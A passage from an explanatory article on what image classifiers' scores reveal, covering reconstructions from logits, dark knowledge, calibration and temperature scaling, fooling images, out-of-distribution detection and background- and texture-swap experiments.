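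Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, repeated the reconstruction on more modern networks, ResNet-152 and Inception-V3. They trained an image generator against a second network that checked whether each picture looked natural and matched the logits. The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, though one turned a red T-shirt purple. They lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects, such as the number of hockey players in a picture. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position are lost because the classifiers train on altered copies of each photograph, which makes them less sensitive to such changes.

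Four people then compared pairs of reconstructions of 64 images and chose the one closer to the original. When both methods used the same network's logits, they preferred the new method to Dosovitskiy and Brox's 87.5% of the time. They also preferred reconstructions from a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial perturbations over those from an ordinary ResNet-152, by 76.5% to 23.5%. The panel was small, and the older method scored slightly better on an automatic measure of visual similarity, perhaps because it had been trained on a similar measure. The comparisons confirm that the scores of newer networks retain much of a picture's appearance, but they used all the logits, so they don't repeat the top-five test.

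### Colour in the scores and colour in the decision

Being able to recover an apple's colour from the scores doesn't mean that the network used colour to recognise the apple, as an invented classifier with three labels shows.

| Picture | Logits for apple, lime, tomato | Probabilities for apple, lime, tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Green apple | 6, 1, −1 | 0.992, 0.0067, 0.0009 |
| Red apple | 6, −1, 1 | 0.992, 0.0009, 0.0067 |

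Anyone can tell the apple's colour every time by comparing the scores for "lime" and "tomato", even though colour has no effect on the top label or its confidence score.

An experimenter can test whether colour matters to a real network by changing an image's hue and running the classifier again. The recoloured apples also provided this test. From AlexNet's predictions for the three pictures, Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that colour can be very important for classification, at least in some cases. This conclusion does not depend on any reconstruction. However, it comes from one photograph, and the network may have responded partly to how unusual a blue apple is.

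The reverse inference is safer. If a change to a picture leaves every logit the same, it cannot have changed the label, so if mirroring a photograph barely changes a network's logits, the network is making little use of left and right. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence that the information is missing. When Teterwak and colleagues applied Dosovitskiy and Brox's method to a modern network, it produced only a blur for a rabbit, but their own generator recovered much more object detail from the same network's logits.

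### What a runner-up label may mean

A high-scoring wrong label can be another guess at the main object, as "syringe" was for the screwdriver, or the correct name for something else in the picture. The two cases are hard to tell apart in ImageNet because each photograph has only one label, even when several would fit.

A label that the dataset counts as wrong may be a good answer. Stock and Cissé (2018), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used studies with human participants and concluded that scoring against the standard labels vastly underestimates how accurate such networks are. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, had people relabel the validation photographs and allowed more than one label for each. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few leading models and judged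 that nearly half were not mistakes.

If "syringe" ranks second for a screwdriver, the network has trouble telling two shapes apart, but if "tennis ball" ranks second for a photograph of a dog with a ball, the network may have recognised both objects without confusing them. The size of the score doesn't distinguish these cases, because softmax makes the labels compete in both. Covering part of the image can help. Covering the ball should lower the logit for "tennis ball" and leave the dog's roughly level, whereas covering the screwdriver should lower the logits for both "screwdriver" and "syringe". Separate saliency maps for the top labels are a quicker but less reliable test.

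### Groups of labels and maps of images

Scores collected over many images also mix the two kinds of association. Hinton and colleagues worked with JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They grouped the labels that their network tended to predict together, without using the true labels. One group consisted of car models that look alike, such as the Toyota Corolla E100 and the Opel Astra. Another contained "tea party", "Easter", "bridal shower" and "baby shower", whose images may have tables, food and guests in common. A third contained several kinds of bridge and "chimney".

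Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, compared such associations with the words' meanings. He extracted the main patterns in GoogLeNet's scores for the ImageNet training photographs and used them to find each label's nearest neighbours, then found its nearest neighbours in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

| Label | Near it in the network's scores | Near it in WordNet |
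|---|---|---|
| mushroom | bolete, agaric, stinkhorn | cucumber, artichoke, broccoli |
| soccer ball | rugby ball, racket, football helmet | croquet ball, golf ball, baseball |
| red wine | wine bottle, beer glass, goblet | eggnog, espresso, menu |

Lu calls the score-based measure visual similarity. The name fits the mushrooms, since boletes and agarics are fungi that look much like them. It fits the red wine less well, because wine is often in a goblet but doesn't look like one. In one of Lu's patterns, the five top-ranked labels were "zebra", "tiger", "chickadee", "school bus" and "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. He interprets such patterns as visual features that the objects share. A reasonable guess here is high-contrast markings, but confirming it would require altering the markings.

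Many of these associations match human categories. The 100 labels of CIFAR-100 belong to 20 broader groups, such as flowers, trees and small mammals. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, averaged several networks' probabilities over the training images of each label. For most groups, the other labels in the same group scored higher than those outside it. For images of maples, "oak" and "willow" scored above "palm". The networks were trained with one label per image and no information about the groups.

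A confusion matrix provides a coarser version of this structure. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared two tables for CIFAR-100. One gave the average probability that ResNet-152 assigned to each label for each class of image, and the other gave how often the much smaller ResNet-18 chose each label as its top answer. With the correct answers left out, the correlation between the tables was 0.85, but their distributions over the wrong labels had an average overlap of only 0.38, where 1 means identical. A confusion matrix is therefore a fair guide to which labels a network associates, but a poor guide to how strongly it associates them. Kang and Kim also trained each network to reproduce its own confusion table. This improved accuracy in most cases, but accuracy fell when the training went on for too long, which they attribute partly to unhelpful confusions such as bird with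 car.

Tables of labels average over images, which hides exceptions. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, built a tool called DarkSight that draws each image as a point on a flat map. DarkSight trains a very simple classifier that takes only the points' positions as input, and adjusts both the positions and this classifier until its probabilities match the original network's. Images with similar lists of scores end up close together. The map is an output-level view because each image affects its position only through its scores.

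Xu and colleagues compared DarkSight with t-SNE, a standard method for drawing such maps, which tends to produce neatly separated clusters even when many images lie close to the boundary between two labels. On CIFAR-10, DarkSight placed 38 images along a curve between "plane" and "bird", and the network's probabilities shifted smoothly from one label to the other along it. The t-SNE maps squeezed the same images into a small area, where an engineer could easily miss them. An engineer who finds the 38 images can then look at them for a common cause, such as sky or outstretched wings. The map can't show which of these is responsible because it is made only from the scores.

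DarkSight also marks unusual combinations of scores. A picture scored 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog" and another scored 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "airplane" have the same entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Xu and colleagues argue that the second prediction deserves less trust, because the classifier rarely pairs "cat" with "airplane", and that such a picture should land in a sparse part of the map.

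### How training changes the losing scores

Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, divide dark knowledge into two parts. For an image $x$ with label $k$, they write the network's list of probabilities as

$$f(x) = \mu_k + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average list for all images with that label and $\delta(x)$ is the image's deviation from the average. The averages contain the similarities between labels. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they linked the animals with one another and "bird" with "airplane". A red apple and a green apple with the same label have the same average, so any trace of their colours must be in the deviations. The deviations will also contain noise, since the formula assigns them everything that the average leaves out.

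Ordinary training targets a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label, so both parts of dark knowledge are by-products, and some training methods suppress them. Label smoothing, for example, takes a little of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over the whole list. With 1,000 labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the others. For an image of a BMW, "garbage truck" and "carrot" have the same target, and the loss is lowest when their logits are equal, both 9.1 below the correct label's.

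*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing draws the features of images with the same label into tighter clusters and removes information from the logits about how an image resembles other classes. Networks trained with smoothing were worse teachers for distillation, even though they were often more accurate themselves. Similar scores for all the classes below the top one may therefore reflect the training method more than the photograph.

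Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described a more extreme effect in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*. When training continues long after a network classifies its training images correctly, the features of all the images with one label shrink towards a single point. The points for different labels spread out until they are equally far from one another, and each label's weights line up with its own point. If the collapse were complete and the correct label's logit were $a$, every other label's logit would be

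$$-\frac{a}{K-1}$$

apart from the constants, where $K$ is the number of labels. All the losing labels would tie, and the list would contain nothing beyond the winner. Real networks only approach this limit. The collapse also concerns training images, whereas Teterwak's team reconstructed photographs that the classifiers had not trained on.

The losing probabilities also differ less from one another in larger networks. Li and colleagues measured their spread within five groups of CIFAR-100 labels and found a standard deviation of 0.025 for the small ResNet-20, 0.010 for a wider network and 0.008 for a large ResNeXt. The order of the labels matched reference rankings about equally well in all three, with average agreement of 0.64, 0.66 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The reference rankings came from averages of such networks' own scores, so the agreement shows that the order is stable across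 sizes, but not that it is correct.

Scores with a smaller spread can carry just as much information. If two losing labels have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 in a small network and 0.02 and 0.01 in a large one, the spread falls tenfold, but one label is still twice as probable as the other. Distillation results suggest that a larger teacher's scores retain this information in a form that student networks have trouble using. Across twelve combinations of dataset and student network, the students averaged 60.5% accuracy without a teacher, 62.5% with a smaller teacher and 61.6% with a larger one. When Li and colleagues rescaled the larger teacher's scores to exaggerate the differences among the losing labels, the average rose to 64.0%.

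The exact runners-up in a top-three list are less stable than the overall order suggests. Li and colleagues compared a ResNeXt-50 with a larger ResNeXt-101 on a set of bird photographs. The two networks had the same top three labels for only 21.6% of the training images and shared two of the three for another 56.4%.

Training can also strengthen dark knowledge. Adelöw and colleagues replace the fixed target for each image with a running average that starts at the image's label and is updated with the network's own predictions during training. Compared with ordinary training, their method produced higher probabilities for related labels and larger deviations for individual images. Two networks trained differently can therefore give the same photograph the same top label but very different scores for the other labels.

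Copying a teacher's scores also affects the features inside the student. Kang and Kim compared 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 ResNet-18s trained only on labels, and 20 ResNet-152 teachers, matching features across networks by how closely their activity correlated. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the label-trained networks shared 96. The scores evidently contain some information about the features behind them, at least between networks of the same family. But two features can respond to the same images and still come from different calculations, so the match doesn't show that a student reaches its answers the same way its teacher does.

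## Measurements of confidence: correctness, calibration and unfamiliar images

A softmax confidence score of 0.839 for "cello" doesn't guarantee an 84% chance that the answer is right. To find out how often answers with similar scores are right, researchers have to count the correct ones over many images with known labels.

### Calibration and its error measure

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence $p$,

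$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's top label, $\hat{P}$ is its confidence and $Y$ is the true label. The probability is taken over a population of labelled images. A single answer of "cello" is either right or wrong, so calibration does not apply to it on its own.

In a finite collection, hardly any two images get exactly the same confidence, so researchers group images with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

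$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose one bin contains 600 images with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another contains 400 images with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so this classifier is overconfident.

The result depends partly on the bins, because scores that are too high for some of the 600 images could cancel out scores that are too low for others in the same bin. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. They also note that the usual measure checks only the top label, while a stricter one checks every label's probability. A low top-label ECE therefore doesn't show that "acoustic guitar",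 which got 0.081 for the cello photograph, is the right answer in 8% of such cases.

A classifier can also be calibrated but useless. If 30% of the pictures in a collection show cellos, a program that answers "cello" with a confidence of 0.30 for every picture has an ECE of zero. It would do poorly on the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answers and so reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

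### Correcting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, the temperature. After training, the developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled images that the network has not trained on. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and one below 1 raises them.

Suppose the classifier with an ECE of 7% has only two labels, and every image has its bin's mean confidence. The top label then leads by 2.94 in the first bin and 0.41 in the second. A temperature of 1.34 reduces these leads to 2.20 and 0.30, and the scores fall from 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.90 and 0.58. The ECE falls to about 3%. The first bin's confidence now matches its accuracy, but the second bin's is still too high, because a single temperature can't correct both.

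Temperature scaling keeps each image's labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. But it can change the order of the images when there are more than two labels. Suppose one image has scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top score, but at a temperature of 0.5 the top scores become 0.51 and 0.63. An engineer who sorts a grid of images by confidence may therefore see a different top row after recalibration.

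### How well calibrated image classifiers are

In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that the accurate networks of the time were overconfident. ResNet-152 had an ECE of 5.48% on ImageNet, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.86%. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the figures were 16.53% and 1.26%. The paper suggests this happens because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by the loss on test images, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

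Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. More training data did not explain the improvement. When they pretrained one ResNet on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85%. They suspect architecture matters more.

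Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. Their answers were right more often than their scores implied.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

A raw score of 0.80 can therefore be too high in one network and too low in another, and the viewer cannot tell which from a top-five list.

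Calibration also depends on the images. Under distribution shift, when the images differ systematically from the training images, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same labels, the ECE of the older networks in the study rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated. Their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points because the shift cancelled part of their underconfidence.

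The same effect can cause recalibration to make calibration worse. If a network is underconfident on ordinary images, a temperature chosen on those images raises its scores, which may then be too high once accuracy drops. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted images.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as X-rays from different scanners and tissue samples with different stains. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, the most reliable way to improve calibration on shifted images was to add unrelated pictures of textures, about 10% as many as the original images, to the set used to choose the temperature. This often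 worsened calibration on ordinary images. Developers therefore have to decide which images matter more, and may not know which kind the classifier will receive.

Results from web photographs may not apply to medical images. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of their generation.

### Vision-language classifiers

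A vision-language classifier such as CLIP scores how well an image matches each written label in a list, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The classifier can work "zero-shot", without training on examples of the labels. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy.

Recent measurements give similar averages, but calibration varies by subject. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average zero-shot ECE of 4.43% over ten collections, including 1.60% on the Caltech collection of everyday objects and 9.12% on the EuroSAT collection of satellite images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average of 3.92% for the zero-shot model on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. Prompt tuning, which adapts the text inputs to a task, reduced the average to 3.00%, and the paper's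 own version reduced it to 2.03%. Because these figures are averages over collections, a model with a low average can still be poorly calibrated on one of them.

Calibration also depends on the training method. CLIP learns to pick out the text that matches an image from a set of texts, while SigLIP, a similar model, learns to score each pair of image and text separately. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of everyday postures, found that a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. A SigLIP score reflects how well one label fits the image, not the chance that this label is the best on the list.

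### High confidence on meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that AlexNet would label with high confidence. Their algorithm altered images at random and kept each one that scored higher for some label than any earlier image had. They had hoped for recognisable objects, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns.

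When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. It did better with images built from regular shapes and repeated patterns, which had a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural photographs.

Many of these "fooling images" contained part of the object. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between labels. The region it assigns to "baseball" can then be much larger than the area real baseball pictures occupy, and a strange image deep inside that region gets a high score.

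The researchers also retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate class. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. After fifteen rounds of retraining an MNIST digit classifier, the algorithm still found unrecognisable images that it classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet is an old network, so these figures don't show how easily the same search would fool a current one.

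### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that one form of the problem comes from the architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves the image into a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Every logit then changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top label and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

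For example, suppose the logits for "cello" and "banjo" in the last region are $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.1\alpha + 2$, so "cello" leads by $0.2\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 10$ the lead is 1 and the confidence is 0.73, and at $\alpha = 50$ the lead is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. Temperature scaling only delays the increase. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 95$.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test what happens within the permitted range, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the pixel values back into that range. For networks trained on four collections of small images, at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures still got a confidence above 95%.

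Training can reduce the effect. When the researchers also trained the networks to spread their scores evenly across the classes for noise images and the most misleading images near them, the share above 95% fell to 3.4% or less on three collections but stayed at 50.2% for house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the architecture, adding an extra class so that confidence in the original labels provably can't become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

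### Low confidence as a warning

Networks usually give lower confidence scores to unfamiliar images that were not designed to mislead them. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images. A simple detector could therefore flag any image with a confidence score below a threshold.

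Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. At this threshold, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. The detector worked far better when the familiar and unfamiliar images had little in common, as with a network trained on handwritten digits, which accepted only 0.3% of greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. After the additional training on noise, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 12% of the house numbers but still accepted 71% of the CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like its training data.

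Later detectors use information that the confidence score leaves out. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) lists several, including some that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The energy score needs only the logits and is the negative logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, but their energies are −12.1 and −2.1. If unfamiliar images tend to have low logits, the energy score can help identify them.

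The largest logit alone also keeps this information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines it with other high-ranking logits, chosen separately for each model. On an ImageNet benchmark, the rate at which unfamiliar images were accepted was 6.73% lower than with the largest logit alone. The other high-ranking logits therefore help to show whether an image is unfamiliar, as well as what it resembles.

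All these detectors can miss an unfamiliar picture if it contains a feature the classifier relies on. For example, the invented wolf classifier that uses only the background would give an empty snowfield a "wolf" score of 0.95.

### Confidence stated in words

Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, can label an image without producing a score for every label. An experimenter can instead prompt the model to choose a label from a list and state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The experimenter then bins these numbers and compares them with accuracy, as with softmax scores.

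The same model offers two other measures of confidence. One is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, computed by a softmax over possible next pieces of text, which can split the probability for one object between "cello" and "violoncello". The other is consistency, the share of repeated runs that give the same label. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) notes that most studies have examined only one of these measures at a time, and proposes a calibration method that combines the probability of the answer with the stated number. The probability and the stated number can disagree because the model generates the number as further text, which need not match the probability of the label.

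*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested stated confidence in a range of commercial and open models and found persistent miscalibration. Models that reason with images as well as text were notably better calibrated. The tests covered multimodal tasks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling photographs from a fixed list. The models have also changed since then.

*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tries to make a model's stated confidence depend on the image. It masks parts of the image to vary the visual uncertainty and uses the results to calibrate the model's stated confidence about an object. If this works, the stated confidence in "cello" should fall as more of the cello is masked. An experimenter can check this for any model by masking the cello and asking again.

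### A perfectly calibrated shortcut

Even perfect calibration doesn't show that a classifier uses the right part of the picture. Suppose a collection has 1,000 wolves, 950 in snow and 50 on grass, and 1,000 huskies, 50 in snow and 950 on grass. One classifier uses only the background and another uses only the animal, but both give their answers a score of 0.95.

| Classifier | Mean confidence | Accuracy in this collection | ECE | Accuracy if half of each animal's pictures have snow | ECE after the change |
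|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Animal only | 0.95 | 100% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |

The classifier that relies on the shortcut is perfectly calibrated, while the one that recognises the animals is slightly underconfident. An engineer who chose between them by ECE alone would wrongly pick the first.

The same construction works for any feature $S$, such as the background, the camera or a watermark. A classifier can look up how often each label occurs with each value of the feature and report that frequency:

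$$f_k(x) = P\big(Y = k \mid S(x)\big)$$

Of the images that get a probability $p$ for label $k$, a share $p$ then has that label, so the classifier satisfies even the strict definition of calibration. A conformal prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true one at a stated rate. Like calibration, its guarantee is about frequencies, not about which features the classifier uses.

Calibration can expose a shortcut if the engineer measures it on images where the shortcut fails. In the original collection, the background classifier misclassifies all 50 wolves on grass with a confidence of 0.95. Calculating the ECE for that group alone would reveal the problem, but the engineer has to suspect the background first. A large ECE on new images is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier can also lose accuracy when the animals are harder to see.

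If a confidence score falls when we remove a piece of evidence, the classifier's answer depends on that evidence, even if the scores aren't calibrated. For example, if covering the snow lowers "wolf" from 0.95 to 0.50 while the animal stays visible, the answer depends on what we covered.

Many of the fooling images repeated the same pattern, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies and ran the network again. The network's confidence dropped slightly for many images, which showed that the extra copies had contributed to the score. They took this as a sign that such networks respond to local details more than to the overall structure of an object, since few real objects have long rows of identical parts.

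The size of a drop is harder to interpret. When confidence is close to 1, softmax turns large changes in the labels' scores into small changes in confidence. In a classifier with two labels, a fall in confidence from 0.9999 to 0.999 means that the top label's lead in score before softmax has shrunk by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Comparing these leads instead of confidences avoids the problem. A small drop can also mean that the picture contains other evidence for the same label, as it did when other copies of the pattern remained. Some networks also stay highly confident when only a small fraction of the pixels is left.

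## Experiments that change the image or the list of labels

One photograph of a wolf on grass was enough to distinguish the two invented classifiers, the animal classifier and the background classifier. Trained networks are harder to test because nobody knows beforehand which features matter, and because editing a photograph usually changes more than the feature being tested.

### The editing procedure

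An experimenter chooses a factor, such as the background, and makes a second version of each image in which only that factor differs. The classifier scores both versions, and the experimenter records any change in the top label, the rank of the original label and its logit. A single image may be unusual, so the experiment should cover many.

The experiment also needs a control, an edit that disrupts the picture just as much but shouldn't matter. If pasting a wolf onto grass lowers its score, the cause could be the grass or the rough edge of the cut-out. Pasting the same wolf onto a different snow scene shows how much the pasting alone lowers the score. The numbers below are invented.

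| Picture | Lead of "wolf" over "husky" | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, in snow | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Same wolf pasted onto other snow | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Same wolf pasted onto grass | 0.5 | 0.62 |

All three pictures get the label "wolf", so counting changed labels would miss the effect entirely. The lead falls by 2.5 between the original and the grass picture, but the pasting alone accounts for 0.5 of that. Over $n$ images, the effect of the background is

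$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(x_i^{\text{control}}) - g(x_i^{\text{edit}})\Big)$$

where $g$ is the lead. For this wolf it is 2.0.

### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either from the same group, as a control, or from a random one.

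| Test images | Accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same group | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random group | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the two backgrounds | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Most of the first network's 20-point loss on misleading backgrounds also occurs when a dog gets another dog's background. Without that control, the misleading background would seem to account for the whole loss. Across the models in the study, accuracy differed between the two kinds of background by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine groups. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer labels or larger number of photographs explained this contrast, and found evidence for neither.

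An average over random backgrounds is a poor guide to the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao's team found at least one background that made the classifier output the background's group. The background from one insect photograph made it label 52% of the other objects "insect". The researchers chose these backgrounds because they fooled the network, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary photographs mislead it.

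They also estimated that about 35% of the test images can't be classified correctly without their background. This figure is probably too high because it counts every image that the network got right in the original and wrong on a random background, including those where cutting and pasting made the object hard to recognise.

A network can learn a lot from backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on pictures without the object, and these networks reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. But the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs reached only 18% on one set of such pictures. Information in a picture need not determine the network's answer, as with the colour of the apple in AlexNet's scores.

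Changing the training data gives a further check. When the researchers trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, though it did worse on the original photographs. They also compared saliency maps for two images, and the retrained network's maps highlighted more of the object. This is consistent with the accuracy results, but saliency maps don't measure how much accuracy changes.

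Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, rated backgrounds on a scale of how unrelated they are to the object, rather than sorting them into matching and mismatched. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with synthetic scenery, and inserted objects from 918 categories. To place each pair on the scale, they compared the last-layer weights that ten trained classifiers give to the labels of the object and the background. Labels with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as close.

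Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew in all 35 models tested, including CLIP. The drop from the closest pairs to the most distant was 9 to 19 points. It remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, the particular object and background, and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, the visible boundary around the object. Top-five accuracy also fell, so an unrelated background can push the correct label out of the top five.

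The average combines opposite effects. As the distance grew, most backgrounds, especially natural scenes, made objects harder to recognise, but some scenes with human surroundings made them easier to recognise. The result also depends on how unrelatedness is measured, since distances from WordNet and from CLIP's text representations produced differently shaped curves.

Bersch and colleagues also tested the networks on the backgrounds with no object inserted. The erased object's label was in the top five for up to about 40% of these pictures, depending on the model. About a quarter of the wrong top labels were among the 25 labels closest to the erased object's, nearly nine times the rate expected by chance. Unless the synthetic filling left traces of the object, these networks were predicting objects that usually appear in such a place. A person who saw only the list would probably conclude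 that the network had detected the object.

The researchers also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of the misclassified pictures, many individual patches still held evidence for the correct object, but the network's final answer did not reflect it. A procedure that used the patches to rerank the labels raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. However, most of the decline came from pictures in which the patches held little evidence for the object. The final scores don't show whether the network never detected an object or detected it but lost the evidence before the final answer.

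### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. All four networks in the study had correctly classified the source pictures.

One example combined a picture of a tabby cat with a picture of elephant skin. ResNet-50's top three labels for the skin alone were "Indian elephant", "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". Its top three for the cat repainted with elephant skin were the same, in the same order, with "Indian elephant" scoring 0.639.

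The usual summary is the shape bias. If a model names the shape's category $n_s$ times and the texture's category $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depends on the training images and is not fixed by the architecture.

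Later researchers have disputed what the score measures. The formula ignores images for which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model recognising 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same score as one recognising 80% and 20%. The score also depends on the list of permitted labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the top answer matched the shape for an average of 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. When they allowed only the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same images and networks, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

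The images are also flawed, because style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the texture covers the background too and takes up more space than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that keeping the texture only inside the object's outline was alone enough to raise ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted images raised them on the original test. The comparison with people is uneven as well. Geirhos's participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

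In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a three-by-three grid mainly destroys an object's overall shape, while shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each network and the group of twenty people retained.

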